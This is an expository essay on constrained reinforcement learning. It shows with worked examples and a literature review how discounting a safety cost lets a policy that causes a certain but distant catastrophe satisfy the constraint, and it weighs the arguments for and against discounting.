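# Discounted Safety Constraints and Distant Catastrophe in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

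## Constrained decision processes and how a catastrophe enters them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a safety cost, and requires the agent to keep it below a limit while pursuing reward. Most methods add up both quantities over time with weights that shrink at every step, so earlier events count more than later ones. This is routine for reward, but it means that a catastrophe far enough ahead can add almost nothing to the total safety cost, and a policy that leads straight to it can stay below the limit.

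Take an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a new product, an example that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use to introduce the problem. Some of the things the arm might try would damage it or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. A Markov decision process describes such a task step by step. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (where the arm is, what it holds, who stands close). The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the system moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$, which may depend on the old state, the action and the new state. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Learning is a search for the policy with the largest expected return:

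$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of an outcome $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has all of this plus a cost $c_t$ at every step and a threshold $d$. Achiam and colleagues add up the cost exactly as they add up the reward, with the same $\gamma$:

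$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

The problem is then to find

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own threshold, but one is enough for what follows. The constraint limits the expected cost, averaged over all possible runs, so a single run may have a cost far above $d$ without violating the constraint.

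The framework is older than its use in AI safety. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) sets out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together and guarantee bounds on loss and delay throughout each session, as long as the sender keeps to the agreed traffic. Losses and delays recur, and a network operator wants to keep them low, but it matters little when any particular one occurs. A catastrophe happens once, and a good record afterwards does not make up for it. Much of the difficulty in the rest of the subject comes from representing such an event in a framework developed for delays and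 losses.

Linear programming can solve a CMDP with few states and known transition probabilities, but it does not scale to a neural network that controls a simulated robot through dozens of continuous variables. Achiam and colleagues developed CPO for such problems and presented it as the first general-purpose method of its type to come close to satisfying the constraint at every round of training, not only at the end. At each round, CPO considers only small changes to the current policy, because data from that policy predict the effects of small changes fairly well. It then picks the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under $d$. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. In another, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. The agent incurs a safety cost of 1 for being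 in an unsafe state.

### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

A designer could instead drop the second quantity and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Achiam and colleagues tried this on the circle task with a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous safety costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Any usable coefficient lay between the two, and a designer has no obvious way to find it beforehand. A threshold is easier to debate because it is in the units of the harm, such as the number of collisions or the chance of a fire. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, argues more generally that most problems worth solving are easiest to state with several objectives. Its first example is a government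 that wants to slow a virus and keep the economy going.

Inside the algorithm, though, the penalty usually comes back. The standard device is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which turns the constrained problem into a contest over a single expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The policy tries to make $L$ large and the multiplier tries to make it small. The multiplier works as a price: at $\lambda = 50$, the agent will give up as much as 50 units of reward to avoid one unit of safety cost. Since reward and cost have the same discount factor here, the price folds them into one signal, $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that. Unlike a fixed penalty, the price moves. In the simplest scheme, which Achiam and colleagues used as their baseline, each round of training changes it by

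$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. If the threshold is 0.01, the measured cost 0.03 and $\alpha$ is 10, the price goes up by 0.2. It keeps going up until the agent finds safety worth buying, and comes down again once the cost is below the threshold.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why a CMDP cannot, in general, be turned into an ordinary MDP by adding a fixed penalty to the reward. One of its examples has one state and two actions. The careful action loses one unit of reward, the careless action loses nothing, and the constraint requires the careful action at least half the time. The best policy chooses each action with probability one half. If the careless action carries a fixed penalty below 1, the agent always takes it, and if the penalty is above 1, the agent never does. At a penalty of exactly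 1, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the penalised reward does not favour the even mixture. Optimal policies in a CMDP may therefore have to randomise, and no single fixed reward will reliably single them out.

Limiting only the expected cost is slightly alarming when the harm is irreversible. If the harm has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01, the constraint allows a policy that randomly chooses to cause the harm one time in a hundred.

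The update rule adjusts the Lagrange multiplier only in response to $J_C$. A distant harm that adds almost nothing to $J_C$ will not raise the multiplier, however severe or certain the harm is. Its effect on the multiplier therefore depends on how it enters the sum.

### One event, two ways to charge for it

Let $T$ be the step at which the catastrophe happens, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. $T$ is random because the policy and the environment are both random, and the distribution of $T$ under a policy fully describes that policy's catastrophe risk. A CMDP needs a cost at each step rather than $T$ itself, and there are two natural ways to define one.

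A one-off cost is 1 at step $T$ and 0 at every other step. A persistent cost is 1 at step $T$ and at every step after it. Both fit the definition above if the model includes a "failed" state that the agent cannot leave. The modeller assigns a one-off cost to the move into that state, or a persistent cost to each step spent there. The cost in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues resembles a persistent cost, except that their robot can stop incurring it by leaving the unsafe region. An agent cannot recover in this way from a catastrophe in the sense used here. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms assume every state is eventually reachable from every other, and that this assumption fails in many practical applications because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

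Whether the cost is one-off or persistent changes what each criterion measures. A one-off cost depends only on whether the catastrophe happened, while a persistent cost depends on how many of the remaining steps it affects. In an unweighted sum over an episode, a catastrophe that affects 100 steps adds 1 if the cost is one-off and 100 if it is persistent. A threshold of 0.01 therefore permits a 1% chance of that catastrophe in the first case and a 0.01% chance in the second.

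Two of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey come close to the distinction between one-off and persistent harms, although the survey does not use those terms. One limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states, optionally discounted, and the other limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability can never exceed the undiscounted expected count, so a limit on the count is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability. Researchers often make that substitution because the probability is hard to constrain directly. However, the substitute is less cautious about persistent harms that come late. The count far exceeds the probability when such a harm comes early in the episode, but only slightly when it comes near the end.

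Whether to count a harm once or repeatedly depends on the harm. It seems odd to count a death again every second, but when a reservoir stays poisoned, the duration is part of the damage, and counting the harm only once leaves that out.

### Three policies and three criteria

Three invented policies will serve as test cases. Steps are numbered from 0, and each lasts one second. The policies differ only in when they cause the same catastrophe and how likely they are to cause it. Their rewards don't matter here.

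- The early-risk policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe at step 10 and no risk at any other time. A drone with a dangerous moment just after take-off would behave like this: ten seconds in, either it has crashed or it is safe for good.
- The late-catastrophe policy causes the catastrophe with certainty at step 1,000, which is 16 minutes and 40 seconds after the start. One can picture a controller that lets the pressure in a vessel climb slowly until the vessel bursts.
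- The steady-risk policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at every step from step 1 onwards, for as long as none has happened yet. That conditional chance is its hazard rate, and here it never changes. The average wait is 10,000 steps, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. A machine with a part that may snap at any moment, and that does not wear, is a rough equivalent.

Most people would probably call the late-catastrophe policy the worst of the three, at least if the system is meant to run for longer than 15 minutes. Whether that policy also scores worst under a constraint depends on how the constraint adds up the cost.

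Three criteria are in common use. A discounted constraint limits the expected sum of costs, with the cost at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. An average-cost constraint limits the long-run expected cost per step. An undiscounted episodic constraint limits the expected unweighted sum of costs within an episode of fixed length $H$. The criteria are not new; Routledge's table of contents for Altman's book lists separate chapters on discounted, average and total cost.

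### What a proof of safety would secure

The choice of criterion matters beyond simulated robots, because some researchers hope to replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas.

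One of Dalrymple and colleagues' arguments for the approach is that testing works poorly over long horizons, because the situations a system encounters are likely to drift away from those its developers tested. They also use a very simple example to show how a guarantee weakens over many steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% after a thousand steps and about 37% after a million steps, which take less than twelve days at one step per second.

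This calculation covers errors in the world model but not omissions from the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", so what counts as relevant depends on the specification. They also require the specification's measure of satisfaction to be bounded. A discounted cost meets that requirement because, if no step costs more than 1, the sum can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the system runs. Suppose a developer writes the specification as a discounted constraint and submits the controller that bursts its vessel at step 1,000. If the discounted total is below $d$, the verifier can issue a valid certificate even when the world model predicts exactly when the explosion will happen.

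## What a discounted constraint counts

The controller that bursts its vessel at step 1,000 meets a discounted constraint with quite ordinary settings. With a one-off cost, every term of the discounted sum is zero except the one at step $T$, where the cost is 1 and the weight is $\gamma^T$. A single run therefore adds up to $\gamma^T$, or to 0 if the catastrophe never happens. The average over all runs is

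$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\gamma^T\bigr], \qquad \text{with } \gamma^\infty = 0.$$

With a persistent cost, the terms from step $T$ onwards form a geometric series:

$$\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \gamma^{T+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a persistent cost, the expected cost is the one-off figure divided by $1-\gamma$. This makes it larger by the same factor for every policy (100 at $\gamma = 0.99$), so the choice between one-off and persistent costs never changes which of two policies has the higher expected cost, but it does affect which policies meet a given threshold.

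$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ combines how likely the catastrophe is with how soon it comes. A low value can mean that the catastrophe will probably never happen, or that it will certainly happen but much later. If $\gamma$ is the chance that the run continues for another step, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is the probability that the catastrophe happens before the run ends, which is one argument for discounting. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same expression to a desirable event, safe arrival at a target. When nothing is random, arrival at step $N$ has a discounted value of $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, so the best successful policy is the quickest one. For a catastrophe, a lower value is better, so among policies that are certain to fail at a known step, the one that fails last has the lowest discounted cost.

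Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, already distinguished this quantity from a probability. They defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as a pressure at which a chemical plant might explode, and proved that it equals the expected sum of a one-off cost if the cost has a discount factor of 1. A lower factor gives a "discounted risk", which never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They suggested learning from the discounted risk to keep their algorithm from oscillating, while using the true risk to decide when to stop trading safety for reward. On a six-by-six grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, this combination produced the same policy as learning from the true risk. The result is only partly reassuring, because no square on the grid is more than five moves from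 a dangerous one.

Other researchers have described discounted costs in terms of probability. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) assigns a cost of 1 to a safety violation, which also ends the episode. It describes the total as a failure probability discounted over time, and lists as an advantage that users can interpret the threshold probabilistically. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same link between cost and probability only for $\gamma = 1$, where distant violations count as much as early ones.

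### The scores of the three policies

Suppose a designer wants to allow about a 1% chance of catastrophe and sets $d = 0.01$, with a one-off cost and $\gamma = 0.99$. The early-risk policy scores $0.01 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.0090$. The late-catastrophe policy scores $0.99^{1000} = 0.000043$. For the steady-risk policy, with hazard rate $p = 0.0001$, the chance that the catastrophe comes at exactly step $t$ is $p(1-p)^{t-1}$, which gives

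$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^T\bigr] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{t-1}\gamma^t = \frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = 0.0098.$$

All three are below 0.01, so all three pass, including the steady-risk policy, which is certain to fail eventually. By this measure, certain catastrophe at step 1,000 is about 200 times safer than a 1% risk of catastrophe at step 10.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe by step 1,000 | One-off cost, γ = 0.99 | Persistent cost, γ = 0.99 | One-off cost, γ = 0.999 |
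|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-risk | 1% | 0.0090 | 0.90 | 0.0099 |
| Late-catastrophe | 100% | 0.000043 | 0.0043 | 0.37 |
| Steady-risk | 9.5% | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 0.091 |

If a designer switches to a persistent cost but leaves the threshold at 0.01, the early-risk and steady-risk policies now fail, and the only policy that passes is the one that always ends in an explosion.

Nothing is special about step 1,000. With a one-off cost, a catastrophe that is certain to happen at step $T$ passes whenever $\gamma^T \le d$, that is, whenever

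$$T \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the constraint allows any catastrophe delayed by 459 steps or more. At one step per second, that is 7 minutes and 39 seconds. The constraint rejects the late-catastrophe policy only if $\gamma$ is above $0.01^{1/1000}$, or about 0.9954.

At $\gamma = 0.999$ the scores come out in a sensible order, and only the early-risk policy passes. But the cut-off has merely moved, to 4,603 steps or about 77 minutes, and a vessel that takes two hours to burst would pass again. Every $\gamma$ below 1 has such a cut-off if the threshold is positive. (Checking the constraint again at step 900 would catch the original explosion, which would then have a weight of 0.37, but the constraint as defined here applies only from the start.)

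### Turning the threshold into a probability

A discounted constraint does still limit the probability of an early catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens at or before step $H$, then $\gamma^T$ is at least $\gamma^H$. It follows that $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \ge \gamma^H \, P(T \le H)$, and any policy that satisfies the constraint has

$$P(T \le H) \le d\,\gamma^{-H}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1.1% within 10 steps and 2.7% within 100. From step 459 onwards, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability. The bound can't be tightened without more information about the policy, because a policy whose whole risk falls at step $H$ reaches it exactly.

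To guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$ over $H$ steps, the designer can set the threshold to $d = \delta\gamma^H$. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, the threshold has to be about $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, or 0.0037 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A designer who set it to 0.01, intending a 1% risk, would set it too high by a factor of about 23,000 in the first case and less than 3 in the second.

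Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound that also covers harms that can recur. They spread the permitted risk $\delta$ evenly over the steps and discount each step's share along with the cost. Without further correction, their guarantee on the risk is weaker than $\delta$ by at most

$$\frac{\delta H (1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^H}.$$

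They correctly point out that, for a fixed number of steps, this error shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the $\gamma^H$ in the denominator matters more with every added step. For a target of 1% over 1,000 steps, their exact formula guarantees a risk of at most 1.7% at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 2,300%, which guarantees nothing. If the target must hold exactly, they tighten each step's share so that the total is $\delta\gamma^H$, the same threshold as above. They still used a discount factor below 1, together with a smoothed cost, because it performed better in their experiments.

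The tighter threshold is safe, but it restricts early risk far more than late risk. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit of $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ permits a 1% chance of catastrophe at step 1,000 but only about 1 chance in 2 million at step 10. The early-risk policy has exactly the overall risk the designer meant to allow, yet it exceeds this limit by a factor of about 21,000. So the designer must either permit late catastrophes or forbid nearly all early risk, including risk that might be worth taking. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses theoretical bounds to argue that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between safety and reward than limiting cumulative cost.

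Persistent costs bring a related trap. A designer may prefer to state the limit as a rate, such as "no more than 10% of steps in danger". *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts such a rate into a discounted threshold with the approximation

$$d \approx \frac{d_{\text{rate}}}{1-\gamma},$$

which gives $0.1/0.01 = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The conversion assumes that the dangerous steps fall evenly over time. A persistent harm does the opposite, as all its costs come after step $T$. If a policy is safe until step 230 and in danger from then on, its discounted cost is about 9.9, just inside the limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps it would spend 77% of the time in danger.

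### Steps are not seconds

Discounting applies per step, however long a step lasts. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, a common measure of how far ahead a discounted sum reaches. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 100 steps, which is 100 seconds for a controller that acts once a second but only 10 seconds for one that acts ten times a second.

Suppose an engineer speeds up the control loop in this way and leaves $\gamma$ and $d$ unchanged. The vessel still bursts after 1,000 seconds, but that is now step 10,000, so the burst's weight drops from 0.000043 to about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. The constraint now allows any catastrophe at least 46 seconds away. The steady-risk machine is as likely to break within the next hour as before, but its hazard rate per step is now 1 in 100,000, so its score falls about tenfold, from 0.0098 to 0.00099.

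If each time step becomes one tenth as long, an engineer can keep the same discount per second by replacing a discount factor of 0.99 with its tenth root, about 0.999. The engineer has to make this change deliberately, because a discount factor copied from another task gives a different time horizon in seconds unless the two tasks have equally long steps.

### Making the catastrophe cost more

Assigning an explosion a cost greater than 1 is equivalent to tightening the threshold, because multiplying a one-off cost by some factor has the same effect as dividing the threshold by it. To restore the full weight of an event at step 1,000, the factor has to be $1/0.99^{1000}$, or about 23,000. The early-risk policy would then have a discounted cost of about 209, against a limit of 0.01.

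A smaller factor, about 232, would be enough to make the late-catastrophe policy violate the constraint. But the designer can calculate either factor only by knowing $T$ or an upper bound on it. Even with the factor of 23,000, a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe satisfies the constraint if the catastrophe comes at step 1,459 or later. Each further hundredfold increase in the cost delays this cutoff by only about 458 steps. A cost that grew over time as $\gamma^{-t}$ would cancel the discount for every $T$, but the constraint would then be undiscounted.

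Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty has to be. They subtract it from the reward instead of using a separate constraint, so the comparison is with the reward that an unsafe policy might earn before it fails. An unsafe state is permanent in their model and brings a penalty $C$ at every step. In a world without randomness, the best policy always takes safe actions if

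$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards per step. $H^*$ is the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the harm itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty has to be above 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10, and above about 23,000 if $H^*$ is 1,000.

The theorem assumes that a finite $H^*$ exists, which excludes states that lead inevitably to failure but may take arbitrarily long to do so. This is reasonable for the paper's main example, since a car going too fast to avoid a pedestrian will hit the pedestrian within the time it takes to brake to a standstill. A slow leak or a worn part has no such limit on the time to failure. In their experiments with simulated robots that can fall over or hit their heads, Thomas and colleagues looked 10 steps ahead and acknowledged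 that the true $H^*$ is unknown.

Very large penalties also make learning harder. Garg and colleagues report that some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy satisfy the constraints, but that too large a penalty often leads to worse results in practice. They cite earlier work that attributes this to large penalties making the reward vary more, which makes optimisation less effective.

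### A threshold of zero

The discount makes no difference at only one threshold, $d = 0$, at least in exact theory. The constraint then requires $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = 0$. Since $\gamma^T$ is positive for every finite $T$, the average can be zero only if the catastrophe has no chance of ever happening. The late-catastrophe policy therefore violates the constraint, though only by 0.000043.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, base their case for hard safety constraints on this fact. They argue that a positive threshold suits costs such as battery use or wear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also object that positive thresholds, such as the usual 25 in the simulated robot tasks of Safety Gymnasium, confuse the problem statement with a setting tuned to make an algorithm work. They want a policy that never enters an unsafe state. They replace this requirement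 with an equivalent one, a discounted cost of exactly zero, because existing algorithms can work on it.

The equivalence also holds for other statements of absolute safety. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) turns a limit that must hold at every step into a sum by counting 1 for each violation, with $\gamma = 1$ and a total limit of zero. Garg and colleagues add up the amounts by which each step exceeds its limit, and keep the discount. With a total limit of zero, any positive discount factor gives the same set of acceptable policies.

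Learning algorithms, however, use inexact estimates of the discounted cost. A safety critic (a learned function that estimates future safety cost) with an error of 0.001 cannot distinguish 0.000043 from 0. Training runs that stop before step 1,000 have a measured cost of exactly zero. More data reduces the error, but slowly. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed at each update to keep the sampling error below a chosen size with high probability. For costs between 0 and 1 and a 1% chance of missing the target, keeping the error below 0.01 takes at least 120,000 runs, and keeping it below 0.000043 takes at least 6.4 billion. These figures are for the worst case. A single full-length run would reveal a catastrophe that always comes at step 1,000, but not one that comes late and rarely.

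Even an exact estimate can be too small to act on. Under the update rule for the Lagrange multiplier, with $\alpha = 10$ and $d = 0$, the late-catastrophe policy raises the multiplier by 0.00043 per round. Giving up one unit of reward to avoid the explosion becomes worthwhile only when the multiplier reaches about 23,000, which would take about 54 million rounds, whereas Wagner and colleagues trained for 1,000. A larger $\alpha$ would raise the multiplier faster, but it would strengthen the response to early costs just as much. Wagner and colleagues also note that under a zero limit the multiplier can only rise, so a method that starts with too high a multiplier stays overcautious permanently.

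Wagner and colleagues' experiments show that violations can persist under a limit of zero, even without distant harms. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed share, normally 75%, of the largest cost reduction available from a small change of policy, and leaves the rest of the change free for earning reward. They compared it with ten established methods on seven tasks, with all limits set to 0. On the easiest tasks, SB-TRPO completed at least 98% of its episodes without a violation. On a harder task, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal among many hazards, the figure was 66%. The safest method on that task reached 89%, and CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, reached 82%, but both earned negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards when such systems are used.

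Zero risk may also be impossible with any algorithm. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that error states generally could not be avoided completely. On their grid, a move goes in the wrong direction 21% of the time, so an agent next to a dangerous square always risks moving into it. If every available policy carries some risk, none meets a threshold of zero, and the designer needs a rule for choosing among policies that all fail it.

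SB-TRPO has such a rule. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their algorithm converges to the lowest achievable discounted cost, even if that cost is positive. When it is positive, the discount again affects which policy the algorithm chooses. Suppose the only alternative to the late-catastrophe policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at step 10 and no risk afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this alternative has a discounted cost of 0.00009, compared with 0.000043 for the late-catastrophe policy. An algorithm that minimises discounted cost therefore picks the late-catastrophe policy, even though its catastrophe is certain.

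## Arguments for discounting safety costs

Discounting safety costs can lead an algorithm to prefer a certain explosion in the distant future to a 1 in 10,000 risk of one soon. The usual justification is that the system may not run long enough for the distant explosion to happen. Other arguments come from ethics and forecasting, where philosophers and economists have debated discounting for about a century, mostly for savings, nuclear waste and the climate.

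### The run may end first

Suppose that a run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. The chance that it gets as far as step $t$ is then $\gamma^t$. If $L$ is the last step of the run, an unweighted sum of costs up to $L$ has the same expected value as a discounted sum that never stops:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{L} c_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Bigr].$$

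The left side counts the cost at step $t$ in full, but only in the fraction $\gamma^t$ of runs that last that long. Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* describes discounted decision processes as equivalent to processes of finite, random duration, with the discount factor modelling how long they last. For a one-off cost, both sides equal the chance that the catastrophe comes before the run ends, $P(T \le L)$. The late-catastrophe policy's score of 0.000043 would then be the probability that the controller is still running at step 1,000.

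Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, use this reading for agents that have to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. They define such an agent's information state as its physical state together with its belief about which task it faces. For each information state and action, they want to know the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe region. They replace this probability with a discounted version, $1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where $T$ is the step of the first violation. They prove that this discounted version equals the probability of no violation before a random ending of the kind just described.

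Li and colleagues do not claim that real runs end this way. They introduce the discount for convenience, because the learning updates are not, in general, contractions without it. They also prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true chance of permanent safety as $\gamma$ approaches 1. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 for a good approximation depends on the policy. The steady-risk policy has no chance of staying safe forever, yet its discounted safety value is 0.99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.91 at 0.999, 0.50 at 0.9999 and 0.09 at 0.99999.

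The experiments used a simulated running robot with a speed limit. On one benchmark, the robot trained on 100 target speeds and was then tested on 30 new ones, some above the limit. The method kept violations near zero, while a conventional CMDP method reduced them but still left many. A robot that accelerates too much breaks a speed limit almost immediately, so these results are weak evidence about distant harm.

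As mathematics, the equivalence is beyond dispute. As a reason to give late harm less weight, it needs three premises:

1. The run really does end with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.
2. That probability does not depend on what the agent does.
3. Nothing that happens after the end matters.

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per second, the first premise implies an average life of 100 seconds. Most industrial controllers run for much longer. If the controller runs for eight hours on average, the matching discount factor is $1 - 1/28{,}800$, or about 0.999965, and an explosion at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.97. This is consistent with the lifetime argument, but it means that the designer should calculate $\gamma$ from the system's expected lifetime instead of copying it from the reward.

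The second premise is harder to defend. Suppose that operators stop most runs early because the agent does something odd, so that the average run lasts 100 seconds. A controller that behaves normally until its vessel bursts gives nobody a reason to stop it. It reaches step 1,000 every time, and the true probability of an explosion is 1, not 0.000043. An average lifetime taken over many policies can therefore be badly wrong for those whose danger is late and hidden. Modelers can fix this by adding a state that represents the end of the run, which the system enters with a probability that depends on the present state and action, and this makes the constant discount unnecessary.

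The third premise holds for only some harms. The argument works only if the danger itself ends when the run does. If a controller poisons a reservoir, the water stays poisoned after operators switch the controller off. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a persistent cost counts, on average, 100 steps of poisoned water after the poisoning, or 100 seconds of a harm that may last for years. Even a one-off harm can occur after the run that caused it. If the controller has jammed a relief valve, the vessel may burst an hour after the shutdown.

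The same argument has been applied to human extinction. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, notes that the economist Nicholas Stern, in his work on climate change, discounts future welfare by only 0.1% a year, an estimate of the yearly risk of extinction. The premises are more plausible here, because the risk is meant to be real and extinction would leave no human welfare to count. But Stern's figure treats the risk as fixed, so it would be wrong for judging a policy that itself makes extinction more likely. It is also tiny compared with the discount rates usual in reinforcement learning. At 0.1% a year, an explosion 1,000 seconds away loses about three parts in a hundred million of its weight.

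### Whether later harm matters less

One could also argue that a harm matters less simply because it is later, even if it is certain to happen. Economists call this pure time preference. *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow, 1995) collects some harsh criticisms of it. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, called it ethically indefensible and attributed it to a weak imagination, while Roy Harrod considered it a polite name for greed.

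Critics of discounting object that the date of a person's suffering cannot make it less important. Parfit gives the standard illustration in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*: at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year from escaped radiation outweighs a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compound interest at 5% actually gives about 285 million, which is hardly more acceptable.) Parfit adds that the people we have special duties to often live near us, yet nobody proposes discounting harm by distance.

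The best-known defence of discounting considers what follows if later people matter equally and there are infinitely many of them. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over an endless future imply some impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption plans. In the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he later reported that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also meet the other postulates in common use. Koopmans did not welcome this result, and Arrow quotes him as having an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

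Arrow restates the argument with less mathematics. In his example, only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation, forever. Without time preference, a finite loss produces an infinite total gain, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left. Arrow finds this unacceptable. He also answers the complaint that the example is artificial. If every generation has the same opportunity, Ramsey's model without time preference still requires people to save at least two-thirds of their income, given Arrow's estimate of how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Arrow concludes that pure time preference must be positive and tentatively suggests about 1% a year.

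Parfit considered the argument that we should discount the future to avoid excessive sacrifice, and his reply is persuasive. If we believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, he argues, we should apply that limit directly when we make decisions. A discount rate is an inaccurate way to express the limit, and using one leads to mistakes. Suppose the same sacrifice would let us prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. Preventing the major one requires no extra sacrifice, but if we use a discount rate, we may choose to prevent the minor one instead.

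Mogensen defends pure time preference on the grounds that we may care more about our children than about strangers, and more about our grandchildren than about descendants we will never meet, without thinking that anyone has a lower moral status. Parfit had objected that such ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. A government that expects deaths from a nuclear test, for example, should not move the test to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead. Mogensen replies that ties do matter to the ethics of harm, since most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one if that one were their own child.

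These arguments concern what to maximise, and they mostly do not carry over to a limit on catastrophe. In Arrow's argument, the required sacrifice grows without limit because infinitely many small benefits are added up. A one-off cost adds up to at most 1, however long the future is, so it does not create this problem. A persistent cost brings the problem back, because its undiscounted sum over an endless future is infinite for any policy with any chance of causing the harm.

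A limit on the chance of ever failing can also demand too much. If every useful policy has a constant risk of failure per step, the designer can keep that chance below 1% only by switching the machine off. Parfit's reply applies here too. The designer can openly decide how much risk to accept and for how long, without treating later explosions as smaller.

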